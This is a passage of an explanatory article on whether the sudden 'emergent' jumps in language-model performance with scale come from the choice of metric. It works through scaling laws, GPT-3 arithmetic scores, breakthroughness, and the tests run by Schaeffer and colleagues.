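# Emergent abilities in language models: whether sudden jumps come from the choice of metric, and how a measure comes to be accepted

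## What is an emergent ability, and how was it first measured?

An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and larger models of the same kind have. The phrase spread in 2022, after researchers at Google, Anthropic and elsewhere collected cases in which successively larger models in a family failed at a task almost completely, until a still larger one did it well. If abilities appear this way, developers cannot tell from today's models what the next one will be able to do, including harmful things. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring rules researchers had chosen.

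### Tokens, loss and model scale

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In GPT-3, a model OpenAI built in 2020, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). To write an answer, the program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in that text.

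Loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

Loss falls in a very regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that a power law fitted the results:

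$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by about 0.84. Similar laws hold for the amount of training text and for the number of computing operations spent on training. In this literature, "model scale" means either the number of parameters or the number of operations. The gains are dependable enough that someone who has trained a few small models can roughly predict the loss of a bigger one. However, a recent theoretical treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), presents the power law as a local regularity, since its slope differs between experimental set-ups and the loss approaches a floor above zero.

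People want a language model to add numbers, translate sentences or write programs, and they need tests other than loss to measure how well it does these tasks.

### Tasks and metrics

A task is a set of problems, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs on those problems into a number. Different metrics can give very different results for the same outputs. Tasks and metrics are easy to confuse because a published test usually comes with its own metric. Suppose a model answers 48 + 76 with 134 instead of 124, and each digit is one token. The table gives the metrics that matter most in this dispute, and the first four use the definitions from Schaeffer and colleagues.

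| Metric | Rule | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 1 if the whole output equals the target, otherwise 0 | 134 scores 0, and so would "banana" |
| Multiple-choice grade | 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | With two options, a probability of 0.49 on the correct one scores 0, and 0.51 scores 1 |
| Token edit distance | Number of tokens to add, delete or change to turn the output into the target; lower is better | 134 is 1 edit away from 124; a bare 9 is 3 edits away |
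| Brier score | Squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome; lower is better | A probability of 0.49 on the correct option scores 0.26, and 0.51 scores 0.24 |
| Log-probability of the target | Sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct tokens; higher is better | Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on the three digits of 124 give −0.90 |

Exact string match and multiple-choice grade are task-level measures, which score a whole answer as right or wrong. Their average over many problems is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. The Brier score and the log-probability are continuous metrics, which change gradually as the model's probabilities change. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens and reversing its sign gives the loss on that task. Token edit distance changes in whole steps on any one answer, but people count it as a continuous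 metric because its average over many answers changes gradually as errors become rarer.

Interpreting a score also requires knowing the test's guessing rate and its resolution. Blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average, so a model with no ability would score about 25%, not zero. Resolution is the smallest difference in performance that a test can show. With 2,000 problems marked right or wrong, it is one problem, or 0.05 of a percentage point.

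### The curves behind the claim

The best-known example is GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues built eight models of the same general design, gave each one fifty solved examples in its prompt, and asked it 2,000 random problems of each kind. Only exact answers counted as correct. The last column below comes from a different test, where the model unscrambled words whose first two and last two letters stayed in place.

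| Parameters | Two-digit addition (% correct) | Three-digit addition (% correct) | Anagrams (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 4.8 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 9.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 12.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 18.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.40 | 25.6 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 39.7 |

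On three-digit addition, a fifty-fold increase in model size raised the score by less than one percentage point. With further increases in size, the score rose to 8% and then to 80%. Memorization does not explain the jump. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. Anagram answers were also marked either right or wrong, but the score on them rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

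Among the first seven models in the table, each is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before, but the last model is more than 13 times the size of the one before it. The table therefore doesn't show how steeply performance rose between those last two sizes.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, set this curve beside the smooth fall in loss. General performance is predictable, they wrote, but performance on a particular task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". They had two other examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, DeepMind's Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter Gopher reached 60%. The other concerned Google models that write short programs, where the share of programs that solved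 a given problem went from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after hardly moving over the previous hundredfold increase. (This is a weaker case, since 6% is not the absence of an ability.)

Ganguli and colleagues argued that performance on a single task can jump while the loss falls smoothly because each task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. A part can vary far more than the whole, just as daily weather varies more than the seasonal average. Their argument allows for jumps but doesn't explain why one would occur on addition and not on anagrams, and they said it was unclear when and why such jumps happen.

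### The definition of 2022

Most later work uses the definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. As scale increases, performance stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

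Their survey gathered dozens of cases, including Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When shown a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, suspected the model's design or training objective, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign, so their guess about what would improve performance was wrong.

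The threshold at which an ability emerges applies to one family of models on one test. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 first scored above chance at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues mention better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

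### BIG-Bench and its breakthroughness score

Many of the cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and a large group of volunteers published in 2022. The tasks range from logic puzzles to guessing a film from a row of emoji. Two of Wei's co-authors classified 210 of the tasks by eye. They listed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fit none of these groups. They admitted that deciding what counts as "near-random" performance involves some judgment.

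Srivastava and colleagues had already proposed a numerical version of that judgment, which they called breakthroughness. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be the scores of a family of models, from the smallest model to the largest. In the form that Schaeffer and colleagues give, the formula is

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

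The numerator is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the worst score belongs to the larger of the two models. The denominator is the median size of the steps from one model to the next. Since one or two huge steps have little effect on a median, a curve that stays flat and then leaps gets a high value. For instance, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, so $B$ is 8.5.

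For the GPT-3 table, the formula gives about 321 for three-digit addition, 33 for two-digit addition and 13 for anagrams, and most people would rank the three curves in the same order. But the 321 is sensitive to small differences in the scores, because it comes from dividing by a median step of 0.25 percentage points, or five problems out of 2,000. If that step had been ten problems, the value would have been half as large. The formula also uses only the order of the model sizes, so it treats the wide gap in size before the 175-billion-parameter model the same as any other step.

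Some BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness, such as detecting figures of speech, no longer showed sudden jumps when Srivastava and colleagues switched to smoother metrics that allow partial credit, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Log-probability rose gradually where accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis for LaMDA on six emergent tasks and got the same result on all six. The loss on the correct answers was already improving among models that still scored near chance.

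They wrote that exact string match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence" when the target is long, but they thought this was an incomplete explanation at best. Accuracy also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to get a long string right, and scores on three tasks with written answers jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. They also couldn't tell from the falling loss at what model size accuracy would start to rise.

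In a still earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan, Katz and colleagues (2020) asked models of the GPT-3 family what 6 times 4 is and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones shifted towards multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest answered 24 with confidence. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size, yet the researchers also saw "phases of learning" in the same data.

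### Three meanings of "emergent"

People have called an ability "emergent" for three different reasons: it appears sharply, nobody could predict it, or nobody trained the model for it directly. Schaeffer and colleagues treat sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties, and the dispute over metrics is about those two.

A change can be sharp and still predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, if a researcher could use the loss of small models to work out where accuracy on addition would start to climb, the jump would be sharp but predictable. Wei and colleagues inferred unpredictability from the flat stretch of the curve, which shows only that the jump can't be predicted by extending that same curve. An ability can also surprise people without any jump, because nobody had thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues stress that a model accepts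 any text as input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone asks the right question.

The remaining meaning is that nobody trained the model for the ability. GPT-3, for example, learned to add by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Wei and colleagues use "unpredictable" partly in this sense, and Berti and colleagues note that others use "emergent" for everything a model picks up implicitly in this way. Such an ability need not appear suddenly. Unscrambling words, which Brown and colleagues thought was unlikely to occur in the training text, had the score that rose most evenly in the table.

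## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues use a short calculation to show how a metric can make gradual gains look like a sudden jump. It starts from the smooth fall in loss and produces a curve much like the published jumps. They add that jumps can also appear when a test has too few questions to register low success rates, or when too few large models are tested. In their view, these three causes together can fully explain a sharp and unpredictable rise.

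### From loss to exact match

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$. Writing $\ell$ for the loss, so that $L$ can stand for the length of an answer,

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where $c$ is a constant. The power law is only an illustration, and another smooth fall would serve as well. Reversing the definition of loss gives the probability of the correct token:

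$$p(N) = \exp(-\ell(N))$$

As the language model grows, $\ell$ approaches 0 and $p$ approaches 1.

Now score an answer of $L$ tokens by exact string match. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

$$p^L = \exp(-L\,\ell(N))$$

Token edit distance treats the same outputs differently. Each of the $L$ tokens is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. The true distance is slightly larger, because a language model can also write too many tokens or too few. (An appendix to the paper prints this formula as $L(1-\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ as the error rate. That is a slip, since it would count the right tokens.)

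Doubling the length of the answer doubles the expected edit distance, but it squares the exact-match score. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.01.

### A worked example

Let the loss halve with each tenfold growth in size, starting from a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.50.

| Relative size | Loss per token | $p$ | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
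|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.4 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from each model to the next, by a little less each time. On an ordinary graph from 0 to 100%, the 20-token score looks like zero for the first two models, is slightly higher for the third and reaches 18% for the fourth. Yet its largest proportional gain is from the first model to the second, where the chance of a perfect answer grew a thousandfold. That gain is only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to see on the graph.

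The values 0.03 and 0.18 appear in both exact-match columns, two rows apart, because the score depends only on $L$ times $\ell$, so an answer four times as long cancels two halvings of the loss. Lengthening the answer therefore shifts the whole curve towards larger models. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, show that for an answer made of $k$ independent parts, the model must be $k^{1/a}$ times as large to reach a given score as for a single part, where $a$ is the exponent at which errors shrink with model size. In the example, getting a 5-token answer right half the time takes 210 times as many parameters as getting a single token right half the time, and a 20-token answer takes about 21,000 times as many.

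A longer answer only shifts the curve sideways, without making it steeper, on a graph that gives each tenfold growth in model size the same width. With these numbers, no tenfold growth can add more than 25 percentage points, whatever the answer's length. A long answer keeps the smaller models' scores near zero over a wide range of sizes. How steeply the score then climbs depends on how fast the loss on that task falls as models grow.

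### Tests too small to register early progress

A success rate of 0.001 is progress over 0.000001, but a test of 100 questions will usually miss it. The chance of getting all 100 wrong is $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. With 2,000 questions, there is still a 14% chance of seeing no correct answers. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, and about 3 million if the success rate were 0.000001.

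Schaeffer and colleagues compare measuring a model's accuracy to estimating a coin's bias. One flip can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, two flips can also give a half, and $F$ flips give steps of $1/F$. Similarly, a test of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, measures the error rate in steps of 1/100. If each answer has 20 tokens and the researcher marks every token instead, the same test measures the token error rate in steps of 1/2,000.

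A researcher can also measure performance more finely without giving partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models attempt each question until they answered it correctly, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and divided successes by attempts to get the score. They found small models with success rates of around one in 100,000, which would appear as zero on a conventional test, and these rates rose steadily with model size. So part of the flat stretch comes from tests too small to detect rare successes, even when only fully correct answers count.

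A tiny success rate is evidence of ability only if it is higher than guessing would produce. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that are common words, such as "it", from a test of naming films from emoji, because a model could guess them by luck. The smallest GPT-3 model's score on three-digit addition may also be no better than guessing. It answered three of 2,000 problems correctly, while answering 999 every time would get about two right, or 0.1%. Repeated attempts don't help reveal a small model's gains on multiple-choice questions, because correct guesses can hide them.

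### Gaps between model sizes

Suppose a laboratory builds only three models from the worked example, with relative sizes of 1, 10 and 10,000. Their scores on 20-token answers are 0.000001, 0.001 and 0.42. On a plot, the scores seem to stay near zero and then jump, because the laboratory didn't build the two models in between, which would have scored 0.03 and 0.18. Real model families have similar but smaller gaps. For example, Google's PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

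Some critics concluded that testing enough intermediate model sizes would turn every jump into a slope. Wei, who was first author on the 2022 survey, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He grants that nobody expects one extra parameter to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. But he argues that even with many sizes tested, accuracy would still stay flat up to some size and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

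Wei here defends the claim that emergence is unpredictable but partly gives up the claim that it is sharp. The worked example supports Wei on the exact-match curve. A researcher who tested the two smallest models on 100 long questions would probably see both score zero, and would expect the next model to score zero too. But the same researcher could see the number of wrong tokens falling. Wei also concedes that almost any task meets the 2022 definition if one starts from small enough models, since a language model with one or two parameters performs at chance on everything.

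Random noise can also produce apparent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that combining the tasks in BIG-Bench with dozens of metrics and about ten model families gives an enormous number of curves, some of which would probably show jumps by chance. Wei accepts that noise may explain some cases but considers many others solid.

### The logarithmic axis

Most graphs in this debate have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each tenfold increase in model size takes up the same width. This can make steady improvement look sudden. If accuracy were proportional to size, four models, each ten times larger than the last, might score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. Those points lie on a straight line when the axis is linear, but on a logarithmic axis they stay near zero at first and then rise steeply. Critics therefore suggested that the axis was creating the jumps.

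Wei replotted a set of GPT-3 arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei also argues that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiples, with each PaLM model about eight times as large as the previous one and each LaMDA model about twice as large.

The GPT-3 scores for three-digit addition support the first of these replies. The score rose by about 0.1 percentage points per billion parameters up to 6.7 billion parameters, by 1.2 points per billion from 6.7 to 13 billion, and by 0.4 points per billion after that. The roughly tenfold increase in the rate after 6.7 billion parameters therefore appears even without a logarithmic scale.

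A more useful choice of axes is one on which the calculation of Schaeffer and colleagues predicts a straight line. Taking logarithms of the exact-match formula twice gives

$$\ln(-\ln(\text{exact match})) = \ln L + \alpha \ln(N/c)$$

so plotting the left side against the logarithm of size should give a line with slope $\alpha$. Hu and colleagues use this plot, and some of their tasks fall close to a line.

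GPT-3's three-digit addition did not improve steadily with model size, even when measured by the negative logarithm of the score. That measure fell from 6.5 to 4.7 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold growth, and from 4.7 to 0.2 between 6.7 and 175 billion, a 26-fold growth. On log-log axes, the slope is about −0.08 over the smaller models and −0.94 over the larger ones. The early slope happens to be close to the −0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss on text in general. If it had continued, the largest model would have scored under 3% instead of 80%.

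So exact-match scoring applied to a single steady power law does not reproduce the best-known jump in the literature. Improvement could still have been gradual if, for example, the loss on addition started to fall faster while remaining smooth. Lucky guesses and a few easy problems may also have raised the smallest models' scores, which would flatten the early part of the line. But the claim of gradual improvement then depends on how the loss on addition behaves, and we can't infer that from the general scaling law for loss.

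### Multiple-choice questions

The formula $p^L$ does not explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a correct answer may be a single letter. On these tests, the grade on a question changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes more probable than every other option. Alpay and Alakkad prove that such a thresholded score can jump even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the multiple-choice grade as a step function, and in their illustration it goes straight from 0 to 1 at a certain model size.

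A single question can flip abruptly from wrong to right as a model grows, but a benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. Let $N_i$ be the size at which question $i$ flips. If no question ever flips back, the score at size $N$ is the share of questions for which $N_i \le N$. The score jumps only if many of the $N_i$ lie close together. If they are spread out, it rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the same framework, treating accuracy as the probability that a hidden score exceeds a threshold, so the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how the hidden scores are distributed.

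For many answers to flip from wrong to right at once, the gain from one model to the next must be large compared with the differences in the model's probabilities across questions. Suppose a test has two options per question, and a small model's probabilities for the correct options are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, so it scores 50%. If a larger model raises every one of those probabilities by 0.01, it scores 100%, while the Brier score falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. If the small model's probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, it would still score 50%, but the same gain would raise the score only to about 51%.

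With the narrow spread, the metric causes the jump. Accuracy can rise sharply with the wide spread only if the probabilities themselves shift a lot, and a continuous metric would also show that shift.

The wide spread also makes the flat stretch harder to explain. If many questions are on both sides of the threshold from the start, a general rise in the probability of the correct options should raise accuracy immediately. But Wei and colleagues found tasks where the loss on the correct answer improved while accuracy stayed near chance. One explanation is that the wrong options also become more probable. A small model might give each of the letters A to D a probability of 1% and spread the other 96% over text that isn't an answer. A larger model that has learned to reply with a letter might give each one 25%. The loss on the correct letter would fall from 4.6 to 1.4, but accuracy would stay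 at chance because all four letters are still equally probable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that in five families of models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as training compute grew. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. This is evidence against a narrow spread, at least on the benchmarks the paper examined.

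They also show that the probability a model gives the correct option doesn't by itself determine the grade. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. Its answer is graded right if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, but wrong if it all goes to one of them. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel out such shifts, because moving probability between wrong options changes the grade only when one of them can become more probable than the correct one.

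A score can also stay flat because models get worse at some questions while getting better at others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Below a certain amount of training compute, the two trends roughly cancelled out. The overall score began to climb steeply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began its second rise.

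One of the hard questions is which way heat *doesn't* flow. Small models tended to favour an option that would be correct without the negation, so a model that improved at handling everything except the negation could become more likely to answer wrongly.

Part of this pattern follows from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked difficulty by how badly models below the threshold did. If the smallest models are near chance on every question, a question can rank as hard only if somewhat larger models, still below the threshold, did worse than chance on it. The sorting does not explain why performance on both groups improves above the threshold, because the ranking did not use models above it.

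### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation of $p^L$ treats token errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this isn't true, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". They justify the approximation by noting that its curves resemble the published ones.

For a single question with one acceptable answer, the formula doesn't require independence if the language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The chance of writing the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. That product is exactly $\exp(-L\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the average loss per token on that answer. Hu and colleagues begin their own derivation from this product.

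Using one average value of $p$ for questions of varying difficulty gives the wrong exact-match score. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, with a probability of 0.98 per token, and half are hard, with 0.50. The average is 0.74, and $0.74^5$ is 0.22. The true exact-match score on 5-token answers is the average of $0.98^5$ and $0.50^5$, or 0.47. The model starts solving the easy problems long before the average would predict, and the hard ones keep the score lower afterwards. As with multiple-choice tests, variety among the questions makes the rise more gradual.

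The formula for edit distance is less reliable because, after an early mistake, a language model continues from its own wrong text, and the loss measured on the correct text no longer describes what it will write.

According to Hu and colleagues, a clean curve also requires the loss on every token to fall with the same exponent and to approach zero. If the loss levelled off at 0.05 per token, the score on 20-token answers would never pass 37%, however large the model. A five-digit answer also isn't necessarily five tokens long, because GPT-4's vocabulary allows "123" to be written as one, two or three tokens.

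How a language model chooses its tokens matters even more. In many tests, the model takes the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random. Under that rule, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.71 always gets a 20-token answer right, whereas random draws would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Each token then has its own threshold, much like a multiple-choice question, and $p^L$ no longer applies.

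Where the formula applies, the score rises steeply but continuously with $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 lifts the score on 20-token answers from 67% to 82%, passing through every value in between. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore call exact match nonlinear and reserve "discontinuous" for the multiple-choice grade.

This explanation assumes that $p$ itself rises smoothly, but it does not always do so. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes individual training runs in which the probability of the correct token rose sharply over a short interval. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps.

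## What did the tests of the artifact argument find?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic answers from OpenAI's models, published BIG-Bench scores, and image-processing networks trained for the purpose. They report that every prediction held. But some of the tests provide much more evidence than others about the jumps that other researchers had published.

### GPT-3's arithmetic under two metrics

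In March 2023, OpenAI gave the public access to four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues treated these and InstructGPT, the versions OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, as one family. They showed each model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers twice, first by exact string match and then by token edit distance.

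The sharp rise under exact match became gradual under edit distance, as the calculation had predicted. With answers of four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar pattern of small models failing and a large one succeeding, while edit distance fell steadily as model size increased. Edit distance also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula requires.

Since the answers were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the metric. An abrupt exact-match curve therefore does not by itself show that anything changed abruptly inside the models.

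The evidence that the models improved gradually is weaker. It rests on four model sizes, the largest with 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. In GPT-3's original results, nearly all of the gain on three-digit addition came within that gap, and two points aren't enough to tell whether edit distance fell evenly between them. Schaeffer and colleagues list a shortage of large models as one cause of false jumps, but the same shortage can hide a real jump. They describe the match between the GPT-3 curves and their calculation as qualitative, and don't fit the formula to the scores.

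Edit distance is also a less natural measure of arithmetic than it may seem. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But if each digit is one token, 978 and 376 get the same score, because each is one edit away from 378. A model could also lower its edit distance a little without learning to add, by learning that sums of four-digit numbers often have five digits and start with 1.

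Schaeffer and colleagues then generated more problems so that they could measure lower success rates. On both tasks, every model scored above chance even when only exact answers counted, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. The small models therefore had some ability on these tasks, even though smaller tests had measured it as zero.

The smaller models may have had very little ability to add. The most common sum of two random four-digit numbers is 10,999, and someone who always gave that answer would be right once in 9,000 problems. A model could do nine times better and still fail on 99.9% of them. Defenders of emergence can accept this result, since Wei and colleagues described the smaller models as performing near chance, which allows for some correct answers.

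### Where the BIG-Bench jumps occur

PaLM, Gopher and other model families with reported jumps were private at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not collect new answers from them and used published scores. They reasoned that if an ability really emerges in a model family, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric. If the metric creates the jump, jumps should be concentrated under a few harsh metrics, whatever the task or model family.

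"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" computed breakthroughness, which it calls the emergence score, for combinations of task, metric and model family. At most five of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench used showed possible jumps, including exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

A high breakthroughness value only suggests a jump. Even a straight rise has a positive value, equal to the number of steps between models, so someone must choose a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) presents breakthroughness alongside BIG-Bench's companion score for linearity. Linearity divides the same range by the root mean square of the steps, and a single huge step raises the root mean square far more than the median. The scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% that gave a breakthroughness of 8.5 have a linearity of only 2.1. For four evenly spaced scores, both values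 are 3.

As a check, Schaeffer and colleagues used cases that Wei had labelled by hand for a 2022 list of 137 emergent abilities. Wei is a leading defender of emergence, so the selection of cases did not favour the critics. The jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

Both figures are less striking than they look, because BIG-Bench did not apply every metric to every task. Many of the 39 metrics seem to have been made for a single task, judging by names such as "gender_minority_stereotype_score" and "targets_reached", and a metric used on one task has few chances to show a jump. To interpret the 92%, readers would also need to know what share of all curves used those two metrics, which the paper doesn't give. If 90% of the curves used them, about 90% of the jumps would appear under them even if the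 metric made no difference.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scored the same task with several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is informative. This is true for tasks that had both a harsh metric and a gradual one, but counting metrics doesn't show how many tasks had both.

It is also hard to tell which metrics are harsh. Wei and colleagues still saw jumps under the partial-credit metrics BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a text with reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a variant of ROUGE, and found that both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

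BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words the output shares with the reference, then takes a geometric mean, so a zero for any run length makes the whole score zero. The three-word output "hello there general" scores 0 even when the reference is identical, because it contains no run of four words. A metric can therefore give partial credit and still exaggerate small changes. The simulations, which do not cover BLEURT, matter to the argument because without them a critic could call any metric harsh just because a jump had appeared under it.

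### LaMDA's answers under the Brier score

A better comparison keeps the task and the models the same and changes only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for LaMDA because its outputs were available through BIG-Bench. On tasks where the model's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when they computed the Brier score instead.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. That makes it a respectable measure of a model's probabilities. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the score can improve even when the model gets no better at the task.

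When a question has several options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions, and on each one gives a probability of 0.7 to an option picked at random and 0.1 to each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. A second model that knows just as little but gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. A family of models that moved gradually from the first pattern to the second would improve smoothly on the Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

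Uniform guessing on four-choice questions gives a Brier score of 0.75, so a falling score is clear evidence of progress only once it is below that level. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a period of training when the score on MMLU fell but was still no better than uniform guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues do not discuss this baseline. Their result shows that LaMDA's probabilities changed gradually, but some of the early change may have been unrelated to the ability in question.

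### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models. They tried to produce some by training networks of increasing size on standard image datasets and scoring each family of networks in two ways.

| Network and images | Score that improved gradually | Score that jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it; CIFAR100 photographs | Mean squared error of the rebuilt pictures | Share of pictures with an error below a cutoff |
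| Transformer, the design behind most language models; Omniglot handwritten characters | Share of characters classified correctly | 1 if every character in a short sequence is right, otherwise 0 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network; MNIST handwritten digits | Share of digits classified correctly | 1 if every digit in a set is right, otherwise 0 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces the jump in the MNIST case. A network that classifies 80% of digits correctly gets ten out of ten right 11% of the time. That rises to 60% of the time at 95% accuracy and 90% of the time at 99% accuracy. The jump looked even sharper when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes.

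In the language tests, Schaeffer and colleagues had switched from harsh metrics to gentle ones. Here they switched from gentle metrics to harsh ones. Miranda later likened this half of the work to an "interventional experiment", in which one changes a single variable and watches the effect. The experiment proves that a harsh metric alone can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but not that the published jumps arose this way, because a network that did change suddenly would also produce a jump under a harsh metric.

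The autoencoder result also depended on the cutoff, with the jump appearing at particular values, including 0.003 and 0.004. The researchers chose their metric to produce a jump, whereas BIG-Bench's creators did not choose theirs for that purpose.

### How many curves did researchers look at?

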